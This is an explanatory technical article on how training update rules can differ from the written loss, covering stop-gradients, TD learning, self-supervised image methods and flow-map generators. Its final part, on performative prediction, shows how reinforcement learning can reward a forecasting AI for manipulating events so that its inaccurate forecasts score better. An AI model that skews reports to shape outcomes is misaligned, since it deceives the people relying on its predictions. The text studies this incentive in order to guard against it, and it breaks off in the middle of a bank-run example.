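# When a training procedure's effective objective differs from its written loss

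## Loss, gradient and update: how training can depart from what is written

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters; a large language model has billions of them. Training changes the parameters step by step so that the model does better at some task, and the training code nearly always contains a formula, called the loss, for how badly the model is doing. Only the update rule, the computation that runs at each step, changes the parameters. Often the update rule reduces the loss, so the formula shows what training pushes the model towards. In many standard methods, however, the update rule differs from the one the formula would suggest. Some of these differences are harmless, but others reverse the direction of training. Reasoning from a loss or a reward to the behavior of the trained model, as much work on AI safety does, therefore assumes that the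 update rule matches the written formula.

### From a formula to a step

Write θ for the list of all parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter alone increases. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the step size, is a small positive number. If L(x) = x² and x = 3, the gradient is 6, and a step of size 0.1 takes x to 2.4. In practice a program estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so single steps are noisy and the average update is what matters. A setting of the parameters at which the average update is zero is a resting point. Most programs also pass the gradient through an optimizer, which rescales or smooths it before the parameters move, and the optimizer counts as part of the update rule.

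Automatic differentiation computes the gradient of a large model in two passes. The forward pass computes the loss through a long sequence of elementary operations, and the backward pass goes through them in reverse, multiplying their derivatives together by the chain rule. A programmer can alter the backward pass without changing the forward pass, and therefore without changing the reported loss.

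Reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that training should make large. The model here is a policy π, a probability distribution over actions or, for a language model, over responses. The quantity to raise is the expected reward, J(θ) = Σ π(a)R(a), summed over all actions a. The reward may come from a human rater or a software test and have no derivative at all, but J still depends smoothly on θ through the probabilities:

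∇J = Σ R(a)∇π(a) = Σ π(a)R(a)∇log π(a)

The last expression is an average over the policy's samples, so a program can sample an action, multiply its reward by ∇log π(a), and step in that direction. This is REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. Suppose action A earns 1, action B earns 0, and the policy picks A with probability p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 both actions have probability ½. A sample of A contributes 1 − p = ½ to the update and a sample of B contributes nothing, so the average is ¼, which equals p(1 − p), the derivative of J.

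To compute the policy gradient with automatic differentiation, programmers write a "loss" equal to minus the average of reward times log-probability over the sampled actions. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a tutorial on policy gradient code, warns that this number does not measure performance. Only its gradient is meaningful, and only at the current parameters with samples from the current policy. For example, suppose a policy chooses between action A, which earns −1, and action B, which earns −2, and a batch happens to contain only A. The loss for that batch is log p, where p is the probability of A. Pushing p towards 0 sends the loss to minus infinity, but the resulting policy always picks B, the worse action.

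### Four things called "the objective"

Suppose a company wants a chatbot to give sound medical advice. Nobody can write a formula for soundness, so the company pays people to compare answers, fits a scoring model to their choices, and trains the chatbot to score highly. "The objective" could then mean sound advice, which is what the developers want. It could also mean the written loss, which is the formula written in the code, whose value the code reports. Here that is the negative of the score. A third meaning is the effective objective, a function whose gradient the average update follows, where one exists. People also use the word for a goal of the finished chatbot, meaning an outcome it tends to bring about across situations, including ones absent from its training. For example, the chatbot might tend to reassure users whether or not its advice is sound.

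Any two of these can differ. A badly chosen score makes the written loss differ from what the developers want, however faithfully training follows it. A model can also acquire tendencies that neither its written loss nor its effective objective describes, and arguments about learned goals are mostly about that possibility. The difference between the written loss and the effective objective is easier to overlook because it comes from implementation details, but one can often calculate it.

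### A stop-gradient that turns descent around

A stop-gradient is an instruction to use a quantity's value but treat it as a constant when differentiating. For example, at x = 3, x² has a value of 9 and a derivative of 6. With a stop-gradient on x in JAX, a Python library for automatic differentiation, the value is still 9 but the derivative is 0. Programmers do this deliberately, often when one output of a model serves as the target for another and they want training to change only one of them.

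Take a model with a single parameter x, whose output is x and whose target is 2x. The squared-error loss is

L(x) = ½(x − 2x)² = ½x²

with its minimum at 0 and gradient x. Descent from x = 1 with step size 0.1 multiplies x by 0.9 each time. After ten steps x is about 0.35, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.06.

Putting a stop-gradient on the 2x leaves the value of the loss unchanged at every x. But automatic differentiation now treats 2x as a constant, so the computed derivative is (x − 2x)·1 = −x. Descent subtracts this, so x grows by 10% at every step. After ten steps x is about 2.59 and the loss is 3.36, and both keep growing without limit. Each step moves x closer to the target's previous value, but the target then moves twice as far as x did.

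When a stop-gradient removes part of the true gradient, the remaining update is called a semi-gradient. In this example, the semi-gradient −x is the gradient of −½x², so the effective objective is the written loss with its sign reversed. The update is still zero at x = 0, but any small displacement from that point grows.

JAX's documentation page *Higher-order derivatives* shows the same kind of reversal in working code. It computes one step of TD(0), a method that learns to predict future reward by moving the prediction for one state towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the prediction for the next state. In the page's example, with three parameters and one observed transition, differentiating the squared error in full gives the update (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2). Adding a stop-gradient on the target changes the update to (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). The prediction error is 1.2 in both versions,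 yet the first parameter moves in opposite directions. The version with the stop-gradient is the intended algorithm, so the difference is deliberate.

### Does the update follow any function?

According to the same page, the TD(0) update is "not the gradient of any loss function". Proving this for every possible loss function takes a little calculus.

With one parameter the situation cannot arise, because any continuous update is the derivative of its own integral. With two parameters, suppose that an update (u₁, u₂) is the gradient of some function J. Then u₁ = ∂J/∂θ₁ and u₂ = ∂J/∂θ₂. For a smooth function the order of differentiation makes no difference, so

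∂u₁/∂θ₂ = ∂u₂/∂θ₁

If these cross-derivatives differ at some point, no such J exists around that point. J exists if they agree for every pair of parameters throughout the parameter space. J is like the height of a landscape, where a walk that returns to its starting point must end at the same height. Unequal cross-derivatives mean that some closed walk would end higher than it began.

In JAX's example, the prediction error is 1 + θ₁ − θ₂ + θ₃, and the update u is that error times (1, 2, −1). So ∂u₁/∂θ₂ is −1 while ∂u₂/∂θ₁ is 2. Because these derivatives differ, the update is not the gradient of any loss function, and the remark is correct.

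What failing the test implies for training is less obvious. Consider two parameters that change at the rates

a′ = −(a − b),  b′ = −(a + b)

The cross-derivatives are +1 and −1, so the update follows no function. Ordinary code can produce it. Writing sg for the stop-gradient, the loss

½a² + ½b² − a·sg(b) + sg(a)·b

always has the value ½(a² + b²), because the last two terms cancel, but their derivatives do not cancel, and descent gives exactly the rates above. In effect a descends ½a² − ab while b descends ½b² + ab, each with the other held constant.

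This training still converges to the minimum of the written loss. The squared distance from the origin, a² + b², changes at the rate −2(a² + b²), so the parameters spiral into the minimum at (0, 0), and their distance from it shrinks about 535-fold with every full turn. The reported loss falls throughout. With finite steps, the parameters converge only if the step size is below 1. At exactly 1, parameters that start at (1, 0) cycle through (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and back to (1, 0) indefinitely, whereas true gradient descent on ½(a² + b²) would reach the minimum in one step.

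Some real training methods use updates that are not the gradient of any function, and such updates may or may not converge. *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (2026) applies the cross-derivative test to a stop-gradient method for training fast generative models, finds that the method fails the test, and describes its dynamics as a two-player game. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) proves that several related updates fail the test but still converge in an idealized setting. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) studies distillation, in which a student policy learns to imitate a teacher. It shows that some common versions, which train on situations the student itself reaches, do not follow the gradient of any function, and it constructs a small decision problem in which the student oscillates without converging.

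The policy gradient, as programmers implement it, often fails the test. Many reinforcement learning tasks use a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The true gradient of the discounted total also multiplies the contribution of the decision at step t by γᵗ, but implementations commonly leave out this second weight. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, built a task with two successive decisions, each with its own parameter, where a reward of 1 arrives only if both decisions are correct. Without the second weight, the cross-derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid σ. They are equal only at γ = 1. When γ = 0.9 and each decision is equally likely to be right or wrong, they are about 0.056 and 0.063, and even this small difference rules out any effective objective.

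In another of their tasks, training ends in the worst possible policy. One parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A in every state, and γ is 0, so the discounted total counts only the first reward. Action A is better at the first decision. At the second it earns 4 less immediately, but later rewards more than make up the difference. Always choosing A brings a total of 99, and always choosing B brings −99, so A is the right choice by both the discounted and the plain total. The update omits the outer weight, so it adds 2p(1 − p) from the first decision to −4p(1 − p) from the second. The sum is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1, so training drives p to 0.

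With only one parameter, though, this update does follow a function, −2p. The policy goes wrong because that is the wrong function to climb, so an update can follow a function and still produce a bad policy. The example is extreme, since few people train with γ = 0, and methods that omit the weight often produce useful policies. Still, the omission is widespread. Nota and Thomas reviewed eight popular algorithms whose implementations all leave out explicit outer weighting, and only one of the eight papers acknowledged it.

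### Four kinds of gap

To predict what a trained model will be like, it is most useful to sort these cases by how they affect the parameters at which training ends.

The parameters may reach the same resting points by a different path, as in the spiral example. Similarly, if the loss is ½(a² + b²) and the optimizer doubles the step for a, the path bends but still ends at (0, 0). The path matters because people usually stop training before the parameters come to rest, and two paths to the same point can pass through rather different models.

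In other cases, the resting points differ. The loss ½(x − 1)² + ½x·x has its minimum at x = ½, but a stop-gradient on one factor of x·x halves that term's derivative, so the update is zero at x = ⅔ instead. This category can reasonably include any minimum that remains a resting point but repels nearby parameters, as 0 did in the reversed example, because training will not end there.

When the update does not follow the gradient of any function, the procedure has no exact objective. One then has to study directly how the parameters move, and may find a quantity that shrinks during training, as a² + b² does in the spiral.

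The remaining kind of gap can occur even when every step follows the gradient of the written loss exactly. The loss may have many equally good minima, in which case the training procedure determines which one is reached. Suppose a model predicts au + bv from inputs u and v, and its only training example is u = v = 1 with target 2. Every pair with a + b = 2 has zero loss. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while an optimizer that doubles the step for a ends at (4/3, 2/3). On a new input, u = 1 and v = 0, the two models predict 1 and 4/3. Researchers call such a preference among solutions implicit regularization. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) that the choice of optimizer for a neural network affects what kind of solution training reaches as well as how quickly it gets there. *Same Error, Different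 Function* (2026) found that in financial forecasting, where the signal is faint, the optimizer determined which of several near-optimal functions the model learned, even when their test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

One case can show more than one kind of gap. The spiral update is not the gradient of any function, but its resting point is still the one the written loss specifies. The effect of omitting the discount weight depends on the task. In one of Nota and Thomas's tasks, the resulting update is not the gradient of any function, and in another it follows the gradient of the wrong function. In tasks that last a single step, the omission changes nothing.

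## Stop-gradients in image representation and value learning

Two large families of methods depend on stop-gradients. One trains networks to turn images into useful vectors without human labels, and the other trains agents to predict future reward. In both, the written loss has an unwanted minimum, and the stop-gradient helps keep training away from it.

### Two views of one image

An encoder is a network that maps an image to a vector, called a representation, which other programs can use to classify the image or find objects in it. One way to train an encoder without labels is to make two altered copies of an image, called views, by random cropping and recoloring, and train the encoder to give both views the same vector. But the encoder can do this perfectly by giving every image the same vector, which researchers call collapse. Contrastive methods prevent collapse with a term in the loss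 that pushes the vectors of different images apart.

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, left that term out. Their method, BYOL, keeps two copies of the network. The online network, with parameters θ, processes one view, and a small extra network called the predictor turns its output into a guess at what the target network, with parameters ξ, outputs for the other view. Each step changes θ and the predictor to reduce the squared distance between guess and target. It then moves ξ slightly towards θ:

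ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

where τ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training. The idea came from an experiment with a target network that had random parameters and never changed. A network trained to predict its outputs reached 18.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object, although the random network itself reached only 1.4%. (To measure this, researchers freeze the encoder and train a simple linear classifier on its vectors.) BYOL repeats the improvement continually, and reached 74.3%.

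A constant output minimizes BYOL's loss over θ and ξ together, but ξ does not move down the gradient of that loss. Grill and colleagues never saw training converge to a constant output. They conjectured that BYOL's updates to θ and ξ are not joint gradient descent on any loss.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the second set of parameters. Their method, SimSiam, runs one encoder f on both views to get z₁ and z₂, and applies a predictor h to get p₁ = h(z₁) and p₂ = h(z₂). With sg as before, the loss is

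L = ½D(p₁, sg(z₂)) + ½D(p₂, sg(z₁))

where D is minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so the lowest possible loss is −1. The stop-gradient is a single line of code, and deleting it changes only the update rule. Chen and He trained SimSiam on ImageNet with and without this line, and with several other changes:

| Change to SimSiam | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | Vectors spread out |
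| No stop-gradient | 0.1% | Collapse |
| No predictor | 0.1% | Collapse |
| Predictor frozen at random values | 1.5% | Loss stayed high, no collapse |
| No batch normalization (rescaling of features across a batch) in the last encoder layers and the predictor | 34.6% | No collapse |

Without the stop-gradient, the written loss fell almost at once to its minimum of −1, but the network learned nothing about images, and its accuracy was no better than random guessing.

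Without a predictor, the loss becomes ½D(z₁, sg(z₂)) + ½D(z₂, sg(z₁)), where D is symmetric. The first term supplies half of the derivative through z₁ and the second supplies half of the derivative through z₂, so together they give exactly half the full gradient of D(z₁, z₂). The effective objective is therefore half the written loss, and training collapses much as it would with no stop-gradient. This calculation does not explain why a version with only one of the two terms also failed without a predictor.

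### Why training can move away from collapse

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, analyzed linear networks, which are simple enough to study with equations. The one-dimensional case already contains the mechanism. Let an image be a number x with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each view add independent noise with variance 0.25. The encoder multiplies its input by w and the predictor multiplies the result by p, so collapse means w = 0. The average loss is

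L = ½E[(pwx₁ − wx₂)²] = ½w²(1.25p² − 2p + 1.25)

The bracket is positive for every p, so shrinking w always lowers the loss, and descending the full gradient takes w to 0. With a stop-gradient on the target wx₂, and small steps, the parameters instead change at the rates

w′ = wp(1 − 1.25p),  p′ = w²(1 − 1.25p)

While the predictor's multiplier p is between 0 and 0.8, the prediction is too small on average, so the update raises both p and the size of the encoder's weight w. A larger w also makes the next target larger, so the size of w keeps growing until p reaches 0.8, the best multiplier for predicting one noisy view from the other. The full gradient would also reduce the error by shrinking the target, but the stop-gradient removes that part of the update.

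The difference w² − p² stays constant during this training. Starting from w = 0.5 and p = 0.4, the parameters therefore converge to about w = 0.85 and p = 0.8. The written loss roughly doubles, from 0.081 to 0.164, so someone watching only the loss would think training had failed.

Collapse remains possible. If p starts above 0.8 or below 0, w shrinks at first and may reach 0. Tian and colleagues show that starting with w² greater than p² is enough to prevent this, and that a faster learning rate for the predictor relaxes the condition. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, alters the result. It brings w² and p² together, after which p changes at the rate

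p′ = p²(1 − 1.25p) − λp

where λ is the strength of the decay. For λ = 0.1 the resting points are 0, about 0.12 and about 0.68. Runs that start below 0.12 collapse and runs that start above it end at 0.68. When λ exceeds 0.2, only 0 remains and every run collapses. So the collapsed solution is unstable only without weight decay, and even a little decay makes it stable within a small region. In practice a little decay still helps, because it makes the encoder depend less on its starting values. In BYOL runs on STL-10, a smaller image benchmark, accuracy was 74.5% with weight decay and 70.6% without.

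Grill and colleagues had explained this differently. If the predictor is always optimal, the online network's update reduces the uncertainty about the target given the online output. A constant output leaves the most uncertainty, so training should move away from it. Tian's team tested the predictor's role by computing the optimal linear predictor and using it directly during training. Accuracy on STL-10 was at most 41%, against 74–75% when the predictor learned by gradient descent, so a near-optimal predictor cannot be the whole explanation. The linear theory suggests a possible reason: the encoder grows only while the predictor is still short of its optimum. The theory also led to a formula that sets the predictor from the statistics of its inputs, without gradient training. This reached 72.4% on ImageNet, almost the same as the 72.5% of BYOL's standard two-layer predictor, which is good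 evidence that the simple model describes some of what happens in real networks.

Other explanations of SimSiam are less settled. Chen and He proposed that it alternates between fitting the encoder to a stored vector for each image and updating those vectors. In support, they replaced the predictor with a running average of each image's past vectors, and training reached 55.0% accuracy instead of collapsing. They acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain why SimSiam avoids collapse. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) disputes their account and attributes the lack of collapse to parts of the gradient that counteract a shared average vector and correlations between features.

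The stop-gradient update has no effective objective. In the one-dimensional model, its two cross-derivatives are w(1 − 2.5p) and w(2 − 2.5p), which would be equal if the update were the gradient of a smooth function but differ whenever w is not 0. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) proved the general result, including the conjecture about BYOL, in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. For the squared-distance loss and smooth networks with a linear last layer, neither the stop-gradient update nor BYOL's moving-average update is the gradient of any smooth function, except for special data distributions. They also proved that if training converges, it generally does not converge to a collapsed solution.

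That result depends on convergence. In their experiment, which trained video encoders for 300,000 steps with both methods, the written loss reached its lowest value early and the parameters never settled. Classification accuracy rose at first, then fell late in training with the plain stop-gradient and leveled off with the moving average. Linear networks are an exception to the general result, because zero is one of their resting points. In 10,000 simulations of a small linear model, the stop-gradient method avoided collapse 82.0% of the time and the moving-average method 92.8%. Because the loss does not show when to stop training, anyone using these methods has to decide by measuring the representations directly.

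### Predicting future reward

BYOL's slowly moving target came from reinforcement learning, where stop-gradients have a longer history. An agent there often learns a value V(s) for each state s, which is the total reward it expects from s onwards, discounted by γ. Suppose the agent receives reward r and moves from s to s′. Correct values satisfy the Bellman equation

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

because the future from s consists of one reward and then the future from s′. The difference on a single transition, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the prediction error, and the written loss is ½δ². With step size η, descending its full gradient changes the parameters by

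ηδ(∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′))

TD(0) puts a stop-gradient on the target r + γV(s′), and the change becomes

ηδ∇V(s)

When things go better than predicted, TD(0) raises the prediction for s. The full gradient would also lower the prediction for s′, although arriving at s′ gives no evidence about what will follow it. (The stop-gradient affects only the derivative, so it does not prevent a prediction from influencing real events.)

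A standard textbook example called A-split shows the consequence. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal chance and no reward. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B and 0 from C. There is no discounting, and each state has its own adjustable value. The true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. TD(0) finds them because it moves the values of B and C toward their rewards, and the value of A toward the average of those two values.

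Gradient descent on the full squared error gives different values. At the minimum, V(A) is midway between V(B) and V(C), V(B) is midway between V(A) and 1, and V(C) is midway between V(A) and 0. The only solution is V(A) = 0.5, V(B) = 0.75 and V(C) = 0.25, which is wrong for both B and C. Yet the squared errors for these values total only 0.125 per episode, compared with 0.25 for the true values.

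The true values have a higher loss because the outcome is random. For any state, the average of δ² equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the target. With the true values, every average error is 0, and the whole 0.25 is variance from the random transition from A to B or C. Full descent reduces this variance by moving the values of B and C closer together, which makes them wrong.

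If a simulator can return to the same state, one can remove the variance term by sampling two independent next states and multiplying their errors. This is not always enough. If A is two states, one that always leads to B and one that always leads to C, but the model has a single parameter for both, then every transition is deterministic. The squared error still has its minimum at 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, while TD(0) still learns 0.5, 1 and 0.

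### Baird's counterexample

TD(0)'s own weakness is that it can diverge in off-policy learning, where the training data come from different behavior than the policy under evaluation. Suppose one parameter w sets the values of two states, w for the first and 2w for the second, and the program trains only on the transition from the first to the second, with no reward. The error is (2γ − 1)w, so w grows at every step whenever γ is above ½. At γ = 1 this is the earlier example of a stop-gradient that reversed descent. If the program instead trained on states in proportion to how often the agent visits them, it would also learn from what happens after the second state, which normally corrects the growth.

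Leemon Baird proposed a fuller example in 1995. It has seven states, and every reward is 0, so every true value is 0. The model has eight parameters, w₁ to w₈. Its estimated value is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each state i from 1 to 6, and w₇ + 2w₈ for state 7. The policy under evaluation always moves to state 7, but training updates all seven states equally often, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

The usual starting point sets w₇ to 10 and the other parameters to 1. The first six states then have the value 3 and the seventh has the value 12, so the target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The update raises the first six values, partly by raising w₈, which has twice the weight in the seventh value. With a step size of 0.01, one averaged update raises the six values by about 0.127 and their target by about 0.150. The error grows from 8.88 to 8.90, and with further updates the parameters grow without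 limit.

The model can represent the correct values, and the average update is zero only when it predicts them, but the updates move nearby parameters further away. Gradient descent on the full squared error with small steps would reach the correct values here, so the comparison comes out opposite to A-split. If the agent followed the policy itself during training, it would stay in the seventh state, where the target is always 1% closer to zero than the prediction, and that prediction would shrink to 0.

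Researchers still test off-policy methods on Baird's counterexample. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) reports that a family of corrected methods called gradient TD eliminated the divergence but converges very slowly on this problem.

### When a stop-gradient gives the right resting points

Shen and colleagues give conditions under which one can read the resting points directly from the loss. Their stop-gradient regression principle applies to losses of the form

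L = ½E‖f(x) − sg(T[f, y](x))‖²

where f is the function to learn, x is an input, y is a possibly noisy label, and T is a rule that computes the target. The learned function may appear exactly once outside the stop-gradient, though it can appear any number of times inside. The target must be affine in y, meaning a constant plus a multiple of y, and both of these may depend on f. There are also technical conditions on continuity and on how fully the training inputs cover the input space. Under these conditions, f is a resting point exactly when

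f(x) = T[f, E[y | x]](x)

for every x in the range of the training data. In other words, f is a fixed point of the target rule once the label's average replaces the noisy label.

When f changes slightly in the direction of a function h, the loss changes at the rate E[(f − T)·h], because the stop-gradient holds the target constant. At a resting point this rate must be zero for every h, so the average of f − T must be zero at each input. Because T is affine in y, its average over y equals its value at the average y.

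For TD(0), T is r + γV(s′), which gives the Bellman equation. The principle does not guarantee that training converges, and it assumes that each output of f can change independently. In Baird's example, shared parameters make the correct resting point unstable.

The principle's main application is to image generators. Many of these start from random noise and move it along a velocity field v(t, x) until it becomes an image, which takes many small steps. A flow map jumps directly from time t to a later time u, so it needs far fewer. One method for training it, MeanFlow, learns the average velocity f over a jump, which satisfies

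f = v + (u − t)(∂f/∂t + (∂f/∂x)v)

Only noisy sample velocities, whose average is v, are available during training. MeanFlow replaces v with a sample velocity in both places it appears and puts a stop-gradient on the derivatives of f. The target is then affine in the noisy velocity, so the principle applies, and Shen and colleagues prove that the true flow map is the only resting point.

Removing MeanFlow's stop-gradient causes the same problem as in A-split. The loss then squares the product of the noisy velocity and ∂f/∂x, and descent can reduce the noise by distorting that derivative. *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* works this out for one-dimensional data with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, using a model family that contains the exact answer. With the stop-gradient, the parameters converge to the correct values. Without it, the mean is still right but the standard deviation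 is about 0.41, so the generator produces far too little variety.

Shen and colleagues also solved MeanFlow's training exactly for an idealized model with unlimited capacity and very small steps. After training for a time k, a jump follows the true flow map for the first part of the interval and the untrained model's map for the remaining fraction, e^(−k). At k = 3, that fraction is about 5%. Real networks share parameters between outputs, so this result does not guarantee that they converge.

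The same team used the principle to redesign two other flow map losses, putting more of the derivatives inside the stop-gradient. Training took about half the memory needed by the versions without stop-gradients. On the small images of CIFAR-10, one redesigned method lowered FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 4.9 to 2.8 with 100 sampling steps. The other scored 47.6 with a single step, worse than the 25.3 of an older stop-gradient placement whose resting points nobody had established, so a correct resting point does not by itself make a better generator after limited training.

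Whether an update follows the gradient of some function also matters little for the quality of the result. On A-split, TD(0) fails the cross-derivative test because A's update depends on the value of B, but B's update does not depend on the value of A. It still learns the right values. The contrast is stronger in the two tasks from Nota and Thomas, where the update that follows no function's gradient still approaches the best policy, because the missing discount weight only rescales one parameter's steps. The update that does follow a function's gradient ends in the worst policy.

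## Predictors and agents that can affect their own training data

In BYOL and TD(0), part of the training target comes from the model itself. A model's output can also affect its target through people who see the output and act on it. A published forecast of a bank failure may cause withdrawals, and a recommended article may change what a reader clicks on next. If programmers then train the model on the results, the output affects the loss directly, because the loss compares it with the target, and indirectly, because it may have changed the target. Training rewards influence over events only if the update rule includes the indirect effect.

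### A forecast that changes its own odds

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building oracles, systems that only make predictions, because these may be less dangerous than systems that act. One way to train an oracle is to grade its probability forecasts with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which reporting the true probability gives a better average score than any other report. Squared error and the log loss used to train language models are both strictly proper.

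Proper scoring rules are guaranteed to reward honest forecasts only if the forecast has no effect on the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes, and most later work on scoring rules kept it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops it. There, a forecaster reports a probability p, and the event then happens with probability f(p). The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f.

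Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecast of 0 gives the event a 20% chance and a forecast of 1 gives it an 80% chance. The only accurate forecast is 0.5. Writing q for the event's chance, the expected squared error is

L = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The other term, q(1 − q), is the variance of the event, which is largest when q = 1/2.

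If the update treats q as fixed, the derivative is 2(p − q), which equals 0.8(p − 0.5) for this f. Descent therefore leads to the accurate forecast, p = 0.5, where the expected loss is 0.25. Substituting f(p) for q before differentiating gives

L = 0.25 − 0.2(p − 0.5)²

so the accurate forecast now has the highest loss of all. Descent moves away from it and ends at 0 or 1, where the loss is 0.20 and the forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points. Starting from p = 0.6 with a step size of 0.1, the first update reaches about 0.503 after 42 steps, while the second has reached 1.

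The forecasts of 0 and 1 score well because they make the event easier to predict. Full descent reduces the variance here by changing what happens, whereas in the A-split example it reduced the variance term by distorting the predictions for B and C.

Log loss reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A forecast of 1 would have infinite expected loss, because the event fails to happen 20% of the time. But expected loss is lowest at forecasts of about 0.165 and 0.835, and a forecast of 0.835 makes the event's probability only about 0.70.

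### Which training methods optimize through the world

Ordinary supervised training treats q as fixed even without an explicit stop-gradient. The program issues a forecast p, waits for the outcome y, which is 1 or 0, and takes a gradient descent step on (y − p)². Automatic differentiation cannot trace the forecast's effect on y through readers' decisions, so it treats y as a constant. On average, the derivative is 2(p − f(p)), the same as with a stop-gradient on f(p).

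Reinforcement learning with the same score does the opposite. Suppose a policy chooses between forecasts of 0.5 and 1, and its reward is minus the squared error. The average rewards are −0.25 and −0.20 respectively, so REINFORCE makes the inaccurate forecast of 1 more likely. REINFORCE doesn't need access to f, because the sampled rewards already include the forecast's effect on the event. Oesterheld and colleagues make the same point about policy gradients and about methods that learn a value for each possible forecast.

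Reinforcement learning need not reward influence. In decoupled approval, which the same paper describes as a related method, the program asks a supervisor to judge actions that it samples independently of the ones the agent takes. The update then has no term for how the agent's actions affect the supervisor's approval, much as if the approval signal had a stop-gradient.

### Stable and optimal predictions

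Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that affect their own targets. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower more interest for that reason, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Parameters are performatively optimal if they minimize

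PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

which is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about. Parameters are performatively stable if they minimize the average loss on that data when the data distribution is held fixed. Retraining a stable model on its own results gives back the same model. In the worked forecast, 0.5 is stable, and 0 and 1 are optimal. In general neither property implies the other, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasizes.

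The disagreement can be milder. In one case of the biased-coin example from Perdomo's team, a forecast of p gives the event a chance of f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p. The accurate forecast is 0.8, with an expected squared error of 0.16. Forecasting 0.9 gives the lowest loss, 0.154, but the event then has a chance of 0.82. The forecast with the lowest loss can therefore be 8 points too high even when a change in the forecast changes the event's chance by only a fifth as much.

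Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced, and it leads towards stable points. In the worked forecast it takes p from 1 to 0.8, 0.68, about 0.61, and on towards 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast its gradient can change. The worked forecast meets this condition, since ε is 0.6 and γ/β is 1. They prove a similar result, under a stricter limit on ε, for retraining that takes only one gradient step each round.

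Without such conditions, a stable point may not exist. If any forecast below ½ makes the event certain and any forecast of ½ or more makes it impossible, repeated retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

"Performative Prediction" also proves that stable and optimal parameters are at most 2Kε/γ apart, where K limits how steeply the loss varies with the data. In the worked forecast, this bound is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5. The bound therefore guarantees that the two are close only when the model's influence is weak.

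Whether the optimum is desirable depends on the application. A lender loses money on the defaults that its own interest rates cause, so it has good reason to take them into account, and the stop-gradient is an obstacle to doing so. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) accordingly treats stable models as potentially poor substitutes for optimal ones and develops methods for minimizing PR directly. For an oracle, a low loss obtained by making events predictable is a failure, and the stop-gradient is a safeguard against it.

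### Why stop-gradients lead to fixed points

For a forecast with two outcomes, every smooth strictly proper score has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

where G is a strictly convex function. Differentiating with respect to p while holding q = f(p) fixed gives

G″(p)(f(p) − p)

If G″ is positive, this is zero exactly when f(p) = p. The stop-gradient update has a resting point at every accurate forecast and at no other forecast strictly between 0 and 1. Treutlein and Hudson prove this for two outcomes in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, and Oesterheld and colleagues extend it to any finite number of outcomes.

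Differentiating through f adds the term G′(p)f′(p). At an accurate forecast only this term remains, so the forecast cannot be optimal unless G′ or f′ is zero there. For squared error, G′ is zero at p = 0.5, so the forecast in the worked example also has a resting point there under full optimization, but it is unstable. Oesterheld's team prove that under mild conditions on a randomly drawn f, an accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal with probability zero.

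Changing the scoring rule cannot fully fix this. If there are two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, one can choose a scoring rule that makes the optimal forecast's error as small as one likes. But that rule must penalize a given misreport exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which is impractical. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In a simulation with five outcomes and forecasts scored by squared error, the average distance between the optimal report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10 across 948 randomly generated linear influences. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, but constructed a class of rules that avoids it within a narrower model.

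Even with a stop-gradient, training may reach an undesirable fixed point. In one of the examples from Oesterheld's team, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors respond to the forecast. The chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)
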